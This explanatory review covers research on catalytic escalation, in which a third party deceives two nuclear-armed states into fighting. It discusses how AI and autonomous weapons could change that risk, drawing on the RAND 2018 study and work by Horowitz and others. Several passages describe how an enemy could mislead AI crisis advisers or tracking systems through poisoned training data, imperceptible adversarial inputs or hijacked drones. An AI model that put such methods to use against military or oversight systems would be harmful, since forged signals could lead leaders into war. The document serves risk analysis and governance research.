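# Research on AI and catalytic escalation between nuclear-armed states

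## What catalytic escalation is and how to judge claims about it

Catalytic escalation is escalation between two states that a third party deliberately sets off, usually by deceiving one or both of them. For example, two neighbouring nuclear-armed states, A and B, might have been trading fire across a disputed border for a week when a small group that works for neither state, and that neither knows exists, breaks into the computer networks behind both countries' air-defence radars. The group shuts down parts of each network and leaves traces that point to the other state. Each state's leaders conclude that the other is blinding them before an air attack. Both governments put their forces on alert, each takes the other's alert as confirmation, and one of them strikes, although neither wanted a war.

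The third party in such a case is called the instigator, and it may be a state or a non-state group. Here it uses a false flag, an act staged so that someone else gets the blame. If the fighting between A and B leads to the use of nuclear weapons, the result is a catalytic nuclear war. Since 2018, researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person directing each step, make such a war more likely. Some argue that AI makes an old and rather fanciful idea feasible, while others argue that it adds little.

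### The Cold War idea

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This was called catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) described it as a chain of retaliation that begins when a third party attacks a nuclear power and the victim blames the wrong state. The strategist Herman Kahn, writing in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), had already listed five ways a nuclear war could start, in rough order of probability, and put catalytic war last. In the usual version, the third-ranked power gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn reported two reasons for doubting this: the plotter would run enormous risks, and the superpowers would probably build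 slow-reacting forces "with a lot of stops in them". He took more seriously the possibility that a desperate country, such as an India losing a war to China, would try to bring about an American attack on its enemy as its only way out. Other writers on deterrence gave the subject even less space, and *On Escalation and Deterrence* (Pool, 1961) described it as one of their afterthoughts. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that a catalytic nuclear war never occurred.

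### Accidents, crossed lines and small wars

Catalytic escalation is easy to confuse with accidental and inadvertent escalation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, define accidental escalation as an escalatory act that a state did not intend, caused by a malfunction, an operator's error or loose control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, the state intends the act but does not know that it crosses a line the other side has drawn. A missile launched by a wiring fault is an example of accidental escalation. An air raid on a radar site is inadvertent escalation if the attacker thinks the site serves only ordinary air defence and the defender also relies on it for warning of nuclear attack.

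In a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (2025) add deliberate escalation to these two and give the three as the usual list. Catalytic escalation doesn't belong on that list, because the three types are defined by what the escalating state intended, while "catalytic" refers to who started the process. In the opening example, A's strike is deliberate, though it rests on a false belief. Johnson (2021), who revived the concept in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, allows for such mixtures and calls a nuclear war accidental if the states fighting it never made a properly informed decision. That usage is defensible, but it leaves out a practical difference. An interlock that prevents an accidental launch gives no protection against a forger who needs the launch system to work as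 designed.

A small war can also draw in large powers without anyone planning it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study this route, in which a treaty or a commitment to a client pulls a patron into someone else's fight. Their most acute current case is the South China Sea, where a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could trigger the mutual defence treaty between the United States and the Philippines. Kahn was willing to stretch the word "catalytic" to cover any case in which a smaller nation embroils larger ones, which would include the First World War. The narrower definition requires an instigator who intends to set the two states against each other. That definition can still be hard to apply, because a weak ally may provoke a crisis to force its patron to act, and outsiders will rarely have good evidence of what the ally intended.

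### How a state learns of an attack and decides what to do

Whether a deception could work depends a good deal on how long its target can safely wait before responding. A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. When two rivals both have this capability, each can do unacceptable damage to the other no matter who fires first, so neither gains much by hurrying. Strategists call this mutually assured destruction. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it led the United States and the Soviet Union to give pre-emption a smaller role in their nuclear war plans.

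A state that doubts its second strike, however, will find it hard to sit out an ambiguous alarm. Kahn's *Daedalus* essay gives an example of how exposed such a state could be. Suppose an enemy aims six missiles at each of fifty bomber bases, each missile has one chance in two of working, and one working missile destroys a base. A given base then survives with probability (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, and the chance that no base survives is (63/64)^50, or about 45 per cent. Kahn put it at better than even, which is slightly too high.

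Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of attacks and order or withhold nuclear use. Early warning, the part that watches for attacks, relies mainly on satellites and radars and can produce false alarms. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in the United States between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, each of which someone had to assess before ruling it out. In 1960 the usual examples of causes were flocks of geese and meteors. Kahn thought such an error would probably not start a war as long as commanders had to wait for confirmation before doing anything irrevocable. He worried more about the precautions each side might take. If one side raised its alert after an ambiguous signal, the other might see this as preparation for an attack and raise its own alert, which would then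 look to the first side like proof that an attack was coming. An instigator would need to supply only the first signal to start this cycle.

Launch on warning leaves less time for confirmation than some other policies. A state with this policy stands ready to fire when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before they land. This prevents the enemy from destroying those forces on the ground, but the state must decide whether to fire using sensor data that no explosion has yet confirmed. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) treats launch on warning as a destabilising posture that a state may still adopt to preserve its deterrent.

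In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that wars result from decisions rather than accidents, including a frightened decision "engineered by somebody's mischief". He explained that a frightened government feels pressure to decide quickly when it believes that striking first brings a large advantage. Without that advantage, it can wait for better evidence. Forces that can survive an attack therefore offer some protection against an instigator whom nobody has identified.

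Better evidence mostly means better attribution, which is working out who carried out an attack and with what confidence. For a nuclear attack, this has looked feasible. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (*Preserving security* (2025)) points to satellites that detect launches and to nuclear forensics, the study of nuclear material and debris for signs of where a weapon came from, but warns that AI might change this. Attribution could always fail in some cases, however. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) imagined a nation that loses two cities to missiles from submarines of a type that several countries own, and asked how it could tell which country had fired. The problem is much more common in computer networks, because an intruder can plant misleading traces. The Modern War Institute essay calls an attack "double-sided" when each rival blames the other, as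 in the opening example.

Software now processes data from many of the sensors before people see it. Decision-support software informs or advises people, who still make the decision. Its users are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and colleagues warn that operators could surrender their judgement to the system in a crisis. An instigator's forged signal may gain credibility by passing through equipment that operators trust, but if that equipment flags the signal as false, trusting operators will reject it.

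### Five links and three grades of evidence

A catalytic nuclear war requires several separate things to happen in order, which the list below divides into five links. These links and the grades of evidence that follow them are working tools made to sort competing claims in later sections.

1. An instigator tries. Some state or group has both the wish to set two nuclear-armed states against each other and the means to make a serious attempt.
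2. The deception reaches decision-makers. The forged signal, video or attack gets past filters and analysts to people with authority over military force.
3. They blame the wrong state and stay mistaken, at least until they act.
4. They use force, where they might have protested, waited or telephoned.
5. The fighting becomes nuclear.

Catalytic escalation that stays conventional needs only the first four. An instigator who acts openly, like Kahn's desperate ally, does not need the second or third.

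The expected number of catalytic nuclear wars per year is r × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5, where r is the number of serious attempts per year and p2 to p5 are the probabilities of each later link given that all the earlier ones have held. Take some values made up for illustration: one attempt every ten years (r = 0.1), p2 = 0.5, p3 = 0.2, and 0.1 each for p4 and p5. The product is 0.0001, or one war in 10,000 years. If AI made attempts five times as frequent and changed nothing else, the figure would become one in 2,000 years. If AI also helped investigators and so halved p3, it would become one in 4,000 years. This is why a finding about one link is not enough to determine how much risk AI adds overall.

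Kempkey and colleagues break down their own subject in a similar way. They multiply the rate of small wars by the rate at which great powers join opposing sides, then by the rate of escalation, then by one minus the rate of successful de-escalation. They mainly judge whether AI would raise or lower each factor and leave the size of the effect open. They also warn that a cause common to several pathways can be counted more than once. That risk applies here too, because a crisis probably raises p2 to p5 together. Leaders who already expect an attack are readier to believe a forgery and quicker to shoot. An average taken over calm years would therefore be a poor guide to the risk during the worst week of a crisis.

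The product also helps in interpreting the Cold War record. The superpowers fought dozens of proxy wars but never fought each other directly. Kempkey and colleagues argue that this does not prove the danger was low, since strong pressure to escalate combined with good crisis management would have produced the same record. The record is even more ambiguous for catalytic war, because attempts may have failed at the later links without anyone noticing, or no one may have seriously tried.

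Claims about a link also differ in how they are supported. The strongest grade is "observed", which means the link has occurred in a real event. "Tested" means researchers have examined the link in an experiment or a game, and "argued" means the case for it rests on a scenario. The American false alarms are observed events. They are relevant to the second link because they show false warnings entering the system in large numbers. The evidence on the third and fourth links is more reassuring, because people caught the errors. However, no instigator produced those alarms, so they do not show how staff would cope with a forgery designed to survive checking.

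Experiments need the same care. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models take part in simulated nuclear crises. Each action on the nuclear part of the game's escalation ladder has a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of an accident, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. An accident moves the action up by one to three rungs, and only the state that suffered it knows that it was unintended. This tests how models handle accidental escalation, so it is at best indirect evidence about human leaders whom a third party has deceived.

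Much of the writing on catalytic war falls in the third grade, including the four scenarios in Johnson's article, which he labels as fictional. A good scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent and can expose a weakness that nobody had considered. It can't show how often such a sequence would occur. Observing the second link in a scenario also doesn't raise the grade of a fourth link that is supported only by argument.

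### The literature from 2018 to 2026

The recent literature begins in 2018 with a RAND Corporation study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* In May 2019, SIPRI published *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume of essays edited by Vincent Boulanin. The paper by Horowitz and colleagues appeared that December. SIPRI published another report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, in June 2020. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published Johnson's article on catalytic nuclear war in 2021. Johnson returned to the concept in the 2023 book *AI and the Bomb*, which is the subject of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*.

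Papers have appeared more often since 2025. The Center for a New American Security published *Averting AI Armageddon* (CNAS (2025)) in February of that year. The SIPRI paper on escalation followed in June, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches* in October and *Preserving security* in November. *AI Arms and Influence* came out in February 2026, and the study by Kempkey and colleagues and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) came out that August.

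## The RAND study of 2018: AI as a strain on deterrence between rivals

In April 2018 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the first of the recent studies, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). It examines how AI might change the chances of nuclear war by 2040, focusing on rivals that already threaten each other. One rival may come to fear that AI has made its nuclear forces easy to find and destroy, or it may take advice from an AI system that the other has misled. Neither danger needs a third party, but both bear on catalytic escalation. A state that doubts its second-strike capability has less time to check a false signal, and an instigator may be able to mislead an AI system with the same methods a rival would use.

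### The workshops of 2017

The study draws on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May. The organisers assumed that world politics would be easier to predict than AI, so they started the discussion from four possible conflicts:

- The New START treaty, which limits American and Russian strategic weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead over the United States by the early 2030s.
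- China gradually expands its arsenal until it matches those of the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses battlefield nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and succeeds.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China and devastates the region.

The participants worked out what forces and sensors each state would have and which uses of AI might appeal to it. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would make a future standoff less stable, although they expected a stabilising counter to every destabilising technology.

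The San Francisco workshop on 25 May had 19 participants. Seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. The participants disagreed over whether AI could find and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes and a second tries to spot them, so that the fakes become more convincing. This group thought that states would be able to hide their launchers because they could fool almost any system that learns from data.

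Fifteen people attended the last workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Geist and Lohn asked them how they would respond to an enemy that used AI to hunt American nuclear forces. The participants proposed attacking the enemy's sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. This may be technically sound, but it would be provocative in a crisis because an attack on surveillance satellites and data links could look like the start of a larger attack.

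Meetings like these collect informed opinion, so their conclusions count as argued rather than tested.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Participants held four views of how AI might develop. It might become a superintelligence that outmatches people at everything, improve suddenly but remain worse than people in some respects, improve steadily, or level off. Geist and Lohn largely set aside the two extremes because the nuclear balance would barely change if progress stalled early, and a superintelligence would make nuclear strategy a minor concern. They concentrated on the middle cases, in which AI outperforms people at many difficult tasks but still makes mistakes. They thought sudden and steady improvement would produce similar results over two decades.

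Even with that assumption, experts disagreed about the consequences, and Geist and Lohn sorted them into three camps. Complacents expected AI to leave the nuclear balance roughly unchanged. They doubted that any system could gather enough data to find hidden launchers or reliably tell real ones from decoys, even by 2040. They also thought that judging whether a rival was about to escalate was so broad a problem that only a machine with generally superhuman abilities could do it better than people. Most Complacents were more interested in technology than in strategy. Geist and Lohn warned that the workshops probably underrepresented this camp, because the AI engineers who came were unusually interested in safety.

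Alarmists believed that AI would expose existing forces or upset the balance in some other way. Some would not trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision, and a few had worked on earlier attempts to build such algorithms, which left them uneasy. Their main strategic argument was that a tracking system could upset the balance even if it did not work, because a rival that believed it worked might build more weapons or feel pressure to strike first.

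Subversionists started from the premise that an enemy can easily trick AI, and drew both hopeful and gloomy conclusions. A state that is sure it can fool the enemy's tracking system can trust its second strike again. But a state may also decide that a surprise attack would succeed if it thinks it can fool the enemy's warning system.

The camps disagree less than their names suggest, because they answer different questions. Complacents are talking about what AI can do, Alarmists about what governments think it can do, and Subversionists about how it performs when someone interferes with it. A tracking system could fail against decoys, still frighten the rival, and also be open to tampering. Whether it frightens the rival depends mostly on whether the rival knows it fails, and a government can't easily inspect a secret system its enemy has built.

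### Why launchers on the move protect a second strike

A missile silo can't move, so an enemy with accurate missiles can target it. Nuclear powers therefore also put missiles on submarines and vehicles. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that China and Russia have land-based mobile launchers for long-range missiles, while the United States, Britain and France do not. An enemy that loses track of these launchers can only bombard the large areas they patrol.

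An attacker that finds a mobile launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. If the launcher moves at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, it may be anywhere in a circle of radius v × t. Each warhead destroys launchers only within a smaller radius r, so the attacker needs at least (v × t / r)² warheads to cover the whole circle, and usually more, because circles cannot cover an area without overlapping.

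As an illustration, suppose a launcher drives at 30 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 2.5 kilometres. If the warhead's flight takes ten minutes, the launcher may be up to 5 kilometres away when it arrives. The formula gives a minimum of four warheads, but the blast areas must overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the number to seven. The attacker needs only one warhead if the flight time is five minutes, but at least 36 if it is 30 minutes. Roads and terrain would confine a real launcher and reduce these numbers, but flight time would still matter a great deal.

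Geist and Lohn took their own figures from an unpublished model built by their RAND colleagues Brien Alkire and Jim Powers. The model accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, and for the speed and destructive radius of each weapon. With a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher takes three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads, both of which the United States carries on submarines. Covering 100 scattered launchers would therefore take 300 W88s or 500 W76s, and the attacker would need to know where every launcher was at about the same moment.

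Accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy each launcher with one or two warheads. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough. The RAND study identifies this as a concern because a threat to use conventional weapons is much easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war. Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist cited in the study, had argued in The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War* that a government might be tempted to disarm an enemy with conventional strikes because doing so seemed safer, and that states with small arsenals would then have little confidence in their deterrent.

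The model implies that better image recognition alone would not make mobile launchers easy targets. The attacker would also have to move weapons close to them, and the defender would probably notice. Geist and Lohn saw an opening for arms control, since rivals could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers and could verify compliance. Without such an agreement, the arrival of these weapons might convince the defender that it had to use its missiles or lose them. The attacker would be under pressure too, because it would have only minutes to strike.

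Satellites have improved since Alkire and Powers did their work. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, two French SPOT satellites could photograph a given place once a day at a resolution of 10 metres. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report that 21 commercial SkySat satellites now average six visits a day at a resolution of half a metre, and that their operator plans up to 30 visits. Thirty evenly spaced visits would leave gaps of 48 minutes, during which the launcher in the example could drive 24 kilometres. One commercial fleet therefore still falls far short of tracking a launcher continuously, although a military would combine it with radar, drones and intercepted communications. Fetter and Sankaran also expect the same technologies to give states new ways to deceive an enemy searching for their forces.

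### Why a system that nearly works may be dangerous

Geist and Lohn suggested that a tracking system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that fully works. Suppose a system gives an attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that the chances are independent. The probability that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the attacker should expect retaliation. At 99.9 per cent per launcher, the probability rises to about 90 per cent. The defender has no good way of telling which system it faces, so it may raise its alert or plan to fire early even when the attacker has only the weaker one. The attacker may also overrate its own system.

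The claim that a system can be dangerous long before it works seems right. The comparison with a fully working system is harder to defend, because a fully working system would remove the attacker's strongest reason for restraint. Geist and Lohn added that a government can benefit from a system without using it to attack, since a rival that fears losing its missiles may back down in a crisis. This gives governments a reason to want the capability even though it makes both sides less safe. Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on this capability.

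Russia's weapons programmes provide some real-world evidence. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a briefing slide about Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a very large warhead across an ocean and steer itself past defences. Geist and Lohn read it as insurance against an American first strike. Russia was also investing again in large silo-based missiles, which would probably not survive a first strike unaided. Geist and Lohn took this as a sign that Moscow had lost confidence in its mobile launchers and was moving towards firing during an attack instead of absorbing it first, a posture close to launch on warning. The link to AI is their inference, and Russian worries about American missile defences would explain some of the same choices.

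In his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist later gave reasons to think that the hiding side would keep its advantage. He argues that some of the data reaching a tracking system will be wrong, and that deciding what to ignore takes a theory that the data can't supply. More sensors also require more computation, and that requirement can grow faster than anyone can add computers. The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test decoys and jamming against them in private. Lin, reviewing the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), finds this persuasive but notes that the computational limit applies to the worst cases, which an attacker might never meet or might handle with an approximate answer.

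Pimpale reaches a different conclusion because he assumes that one country has a large lead in AI. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s, which would let the leading country afford enough radar satellites to watch the whole world in any weather. A lagging country could not build countermeasures fast enough. Whether hiding stays easier than finding may therefore depend on how evenly AI spreads among the nuclear powers. Bracken had earlier argued that hiding is also hard to rely on, because a government can't prove that its deception will work and the enemy may have learned the plan. Armed forces therefore tend to ask for more missiles instead.

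### The trusted adviser

The study's other main case is an AI system that advises leaders during a crisis but is not connected to the launchers. Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that the United States would let a machine control its launchers directly, but they expected AI to influence decisions, as simulations and data analysis already did. They thought that by 2040 a system might play parts of a military wargame better than any person, and that commanders who had seen this would probably give its suggestions at least as much weight as those of human advisers.

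Some workshop participants could not imagine leaders accepting an AI's advice about nuclear war, while others easily could. Younger participants seemed more open to the idea, which suggested that the leaders of 2040 would be more willing to accept such advice. Geist and Lohn feared that people who trusted AI with everyday tasks, such as choosing a driving route, would also trust it with this very different problem. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so an AI would have to learn from simulations and exercises. Geist and Lohn conceded that human advisers lack the same experience. But an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis would also have to deal with an adversary who wants it to fail, which a navigation program rarely does.

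An enemy could mislead the adviser in several ways. It could break into the computers and change the data going in, the answer coming out or what appears on the screen. It could also corrupt the examples the system learns from, either by tampering with them or by behaving for years in a way that sets a false precedent. Or it could leave the system alone and arrange what the system observes. Researchers had already done this with image recognition. They made changes to a picture that people could not see, and the program put it in whatever category the researchers chose. This method can work without access to the trained system, so guarding the computers does not prevent it.

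Tricks that work on pictures would be difficult to adapt to a nuclear crisis. The deceiver might have to mobilise forces in a particular pattern or release statements in a particular order, and Geist and Lohn claimed only that this was possible in principle. Testing would help, but testers can check only for the tricks they think of. In Geist and Lohn's example, an enemy finds a pattern of launches that the system classifies as safe while the missiles are on their way. Even a mistaken belief in such a trick could be disastrous, because it might convince the enemy that it could attack without retaliation.

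When the workshops met, AlphaGo had recently beaten the world champion at the board game Go, and its makers were still working towards a program that could play the computer wargame StarCraft. Lohn and Geist (2018) judged in a companion article, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, that machines fit to help steer a conflict were still far off. Progress since then has been much faster than that judgement implied. By 2026 AI systems had made discoveries in mathematics and physics, and researchers had run language models through simulated nuclear crises. The Complacents' doubts about what a machine could ever work out now look weaker, though their point about missing data still stands. Attackers also have better tools. Pimpale thinks the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model can find could help someone confuse or delay a launch-on-warning system, although he considers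 an outright takeover unlikely.

### How AI might steady the balance

Geist and Lohn also described ways AI could lower the risk. In 1983 the Soviet warning system malfunctioned and reported an American attack that was not happening. Better software might prevent such errors, making it safer for a state to keep its forces ready to fire. An AI adviser that made fewer mistakes than people would also help, once it was past its early years. The workshop participants agreed that the most dangerous time would be just after a new capability appeared, before anyone understood its limits.

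Better intelligence might even lead to smaller arsenals. If a state could not prepare an attack in secret, its neighbours would have less to fear, and the United States could reassure its allies with fewer weapons, which would make its rivals less anxious. Geist and Lohn thought this would require all sides to have equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions and justified confidence in their systems. They also warned that a state might take risks that uncertainty had discouraged if it thought it could predict exactly when a rival would escalate.

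Geist and Lohn's boldest suggestion, which they called "radical transparency", was that a state might share its advisory algorithm with its adversary. The adversary would then know what would provoke a response and would be less likely to miscalculate. It could also act just short of that threshold, or study the algorithm for weaknesses. They answered that designers should assume the enemy will obtain a copy anyway, and should build a system that stays secure when that happens. Sharing looks riskier when a third party might try to provoke a conflict between the two states. The rivals might each have good reason not to abuse the algorithm, but every extra copy would give the third party another chance to steal one and learn what would trigger a response.

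### Rivals without an instigator

The main text of the study discusses neither catalytic war nor false flags. The party that tampers with an AI system is an adversary of the state that uses it, not an outside instigator. The study comes closest to the subject in its remarks on the number of nuclear powers. During the Cold War, most of these states regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy, whereas nine states now have overlapping rivalries. For example, an American system for tracking a minor power's launchers may alarm Russia and China, which fear that it will one day threaten their own. A quarrel between two states would then unsettle others without anyone having planned it.

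Writers on catalytic war nevertheless cite the study. Johnson considers research on how theories of escalation, nuclear terrorism and deterrence apply in the age of AI to be scarce, and he lists the study among the few exceptions. It fits that description, but citing it does not support the claim that anyone is likely to attempt a catalytic war.

The study is more useful on the second and third links, which concern whether a deception reaches decision-makers and whether they blame the wrong state. If AI sorts incoming intelligence, an instigator who fools it gets a forgery past the filter, and automation bias makes people more likely to believe it. Leaders who have learned to trust the system may then keep blaming the wrong state even when a human analyst objects. In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios, for example, hackers leak a fake video into a state's AI-supported intelligence system.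 The video shows another state's commanders planning to attack that state.

Geist and Lohn had in mind an enemy who tricks the machine into mistaking a real attack for something harmless. An instigator would need the opposite error, in which the machine reports an attack where there is none. The experiments with images suggest that both errors are possible, because the researchers could choose the wrong answer. But people are more likely to check a false alarm than a false reassurance, and those at other sensors may see nothing unusual. An instigator also has fewer means than a rival government, because it can't move another country's army to create a suspicious pattern and would have to forge evidence that the army had moved. Researchers have tested the trick on image classifiers, but its use against a government's crisis adviser remains hypothetical.

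The launcher case is relevant to the fourth link, the decision to use force, because a forged warning of attack would be more dangerous when tracking systems nearly work than when both sides know they fail.

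## The argument that autonomous weapons help a third party start a conventional clash

In a December 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues describe how a third party could use an autonomous weapon to start or widen a conventional fight between two nuclear-armed states. In the RAND study, by contrast, the rivals deceive each other. The third party's task is smaller than the one Cold War writers gave the plotter of a catalytic war, and nuclear danger follows only if the conventional fight escalates. Horowitz and colleagues spend about a paragraph on the argument, near the end of a 35-page paper, and do not estimate how likely such a plot is. They use "autonomous systems" mostly to mean machines that follow rules written by people, as an autopilot does, so the argument doesn't depend on recent advances in AI.

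### Why a third party might try

When tension rises between two nuclear-armed states, a third state hostile to both may expect to gain by turning them on each other. Suppose that A and B are fighting a limited war along their border, and A sends autonomous drones against B's artillery. The third state, C, hacks the drones' software and directs them to also attack B's regional headquarters, which A has so far left alone. When one of the drones destroys the headquarters, B concludes that A has decided to widen the war.

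This follows the example that Horowitz and colleagues give, in which the hacker sends the weapon against regional or strategic targets that neither side had attacked before. They offer only an argument for C's motive. They name no state that has considered such a plot, and they don't discuss what would happen to C if A and B found out. This leaves Kahn's old objection that the plotter would run enormous risks. Part of the answer may be that C, unlike Kahn's plotter, needs only a longer or wider conventional war that weakens both its enemies. More governments might take that risk than would try to cause a nuclear war, although C has no way to make the war stop where it wants.

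### Hijacked drones and disowned drones

C could hijack one of A's drones, or it could send one of its own and hope that B blames A. Horowitz and colleagues describe only the hijacking. A hijacked drone, unlike one of C's own, leaves genuine evidence that points to A, because the wreckage is A's and the radar track leads back to A's airfield. B would correctly identify the drone's owner and be wrong only about who chose the target. Studying the wreckage more closely would make B more confident in its mistake. The evidence that could clear A is probably in A's own computer records, which B has little reason to trust.

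A drone is more vulnerable to this than a crewed aircraft because nobody on board can notice the change and disable the system. An intruder might get in through the communications link, physical access, or the software that ground crews use for maintenance. Cutting the link removes the first route but also prevents A from recalling the drone.

Security researchers have remotely taken control of a car's steering and brakes, so the basic technique has been tested on civilian machines. The United States has also lost control of a military drone, an RQ-170 that came down in Iran in 2011. C's task would be much harder than either case, because it would have to enter a guarded military system, learn how it selects targets and keep its access secret until a crisis. The paper cites no case of a third party turning one state's armed drone on another state, so it offers only argument that this could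 be done.

Horowitz and colleagues also consider the hijacking of an uncrewed craft that carries nuclear weapons. This would skip the conventional stage, but they call it less likely. American generals have said they want crews aboard nuclear bombers, although Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons.

The argument that a state could use drones and then disown them comes from research on covert action at sea. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, explains why uncrewed vessels suit hostile acts that fall short of open war. They are stealthy and often cheap, they put no sailors at risk, and many models also have civilian uses. The sea is so large that a state can easily hide or misrepresent what it has done there, and investigators have no crew to question. Baker draws on published work rather than tests, and does not think such uses inevitably lead to escalation, conventional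 or nuclear.

Hiding who sent a drone is easier than getting someone else blamed for it. If B can't tell who sent a drone boat, C's plan fails unless B blames A anyway. In a crisis B may do this without any prompting from C, since A is the obvious suspect. Slow attribution, at least, has been observed. According to The Aviationist's *New Report Blames Russia’s Shadow Fleet for Europe Drone Incursions* (2026), the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that Europe identifies the senders of drones too slowly for timely deterrence.

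### How speed shortens the time for correction

Horowitz and colleagues expect C to act when the fighting is most intense, because B would then have very little time to work out who was behind the attack or what it meant. Autonomous weapons could shorten that time further, because they react faster than people and one automated action can set off the next before anyone can intervene. If B's defences fire automatically at A's drones, and A's drones automatically attack whatever fired on them, there may be several exchanges before an officer on either side asks why the headquarters was hit.

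C succeeds if B retaliates before A can explain. Suppose A needs six hours to find the intrusion and convince B that it was real. The explanation will arrive in time if B waits until the next day to respond, but not if B's commanders fear a second wave and strike back within an hour. AI could also shorten A's investigation, so faster fighting helps C only if it cuts B's response time by more than AI cuts the time A needs.

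Even a prompt explanation might not convince B. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) notes that it is hard to show that a software failure was an accident, partly because outsiders can't observe how much autonomy a machine has. He proposes an agreement under which rivals would share information about their autonomous systems, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends a way for states to signal that they have lost control of an uncrewed craft. The signal would help after a malfunction but would be less reliable after a hijacking, since C might block it and B might suspect A of using it to excuse a deliberate attack. The two governments also need to be talking. CNAS reported that China had frequently rebuffed American efforts to restore military communication links,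 though there had been some recent progress.

Haste also leaves more room for automation bias. In 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, operators of American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The operators had the final say over firing, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. In flight-simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than people without one. Both the observed case and the tested result concern operators carrying out a narrow task. A government deciding how to answer the loss of a headquarters would usually have longer and could consult more people. The claim that whole wars will move too fast for such consultation is supported only by argument.

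Horowitz and colleagues also think that unfamiliarity with autonomous weapons would help C. If so, the danger may change with experience. Horowitz's 2026 article describes three stages in which people trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as they should. C's best chance would probably come in the first stage, when B assumes that A's drones do exactly what A tells them to. Once both sides have seen drones go wrong, B might find A's denial easier to believe.

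### Whether the victim would strike back

Encounters between rival forces are common, but CNAS points out that few major wars have begun by accident. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American Reaper drone, which crashed in the Black Sea, and the two countries did not go to war. CNAS nevertheless argues that a crisis between the United States and China could escalate faster than past ones. In a missile war at sea, the smaller navy can become the larger one within minutes if it fires first, so each side would have a strong reason to do so.

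Drones may also make some incidents less dangerous. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who has studied the question with wargames, tells Space Daily that a state is less likely to retaliate when it loses a machine rather than a person. That applies to drones that get shot down, but C's plan uses a drone as the attacker. If the attack on the headquarters kills B's officers, B may be no less likely to retaliate because the weapon had no pilot. Lin-Greenberg also says that states use drones more willingly in disputes because they are cheap, which would give C more of them to hijack.

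Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, ran an experiment on how people respond to attacks that the attacker can deny. They asked 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to imagine an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. Each cadet read one randomly chosen version, in which the attack was either armed or a cyberattack and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then picked the response they preferred, from doing nothing to using force.

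When the attack was easier to deny, the cadets were more likely to choose a response that went further than the attack, but the responses they chose were less intense. The first result may come partly from how the study counted escalation, because an open armed attack by the Iranian army is already so severe that few of the available responses could exceed it.

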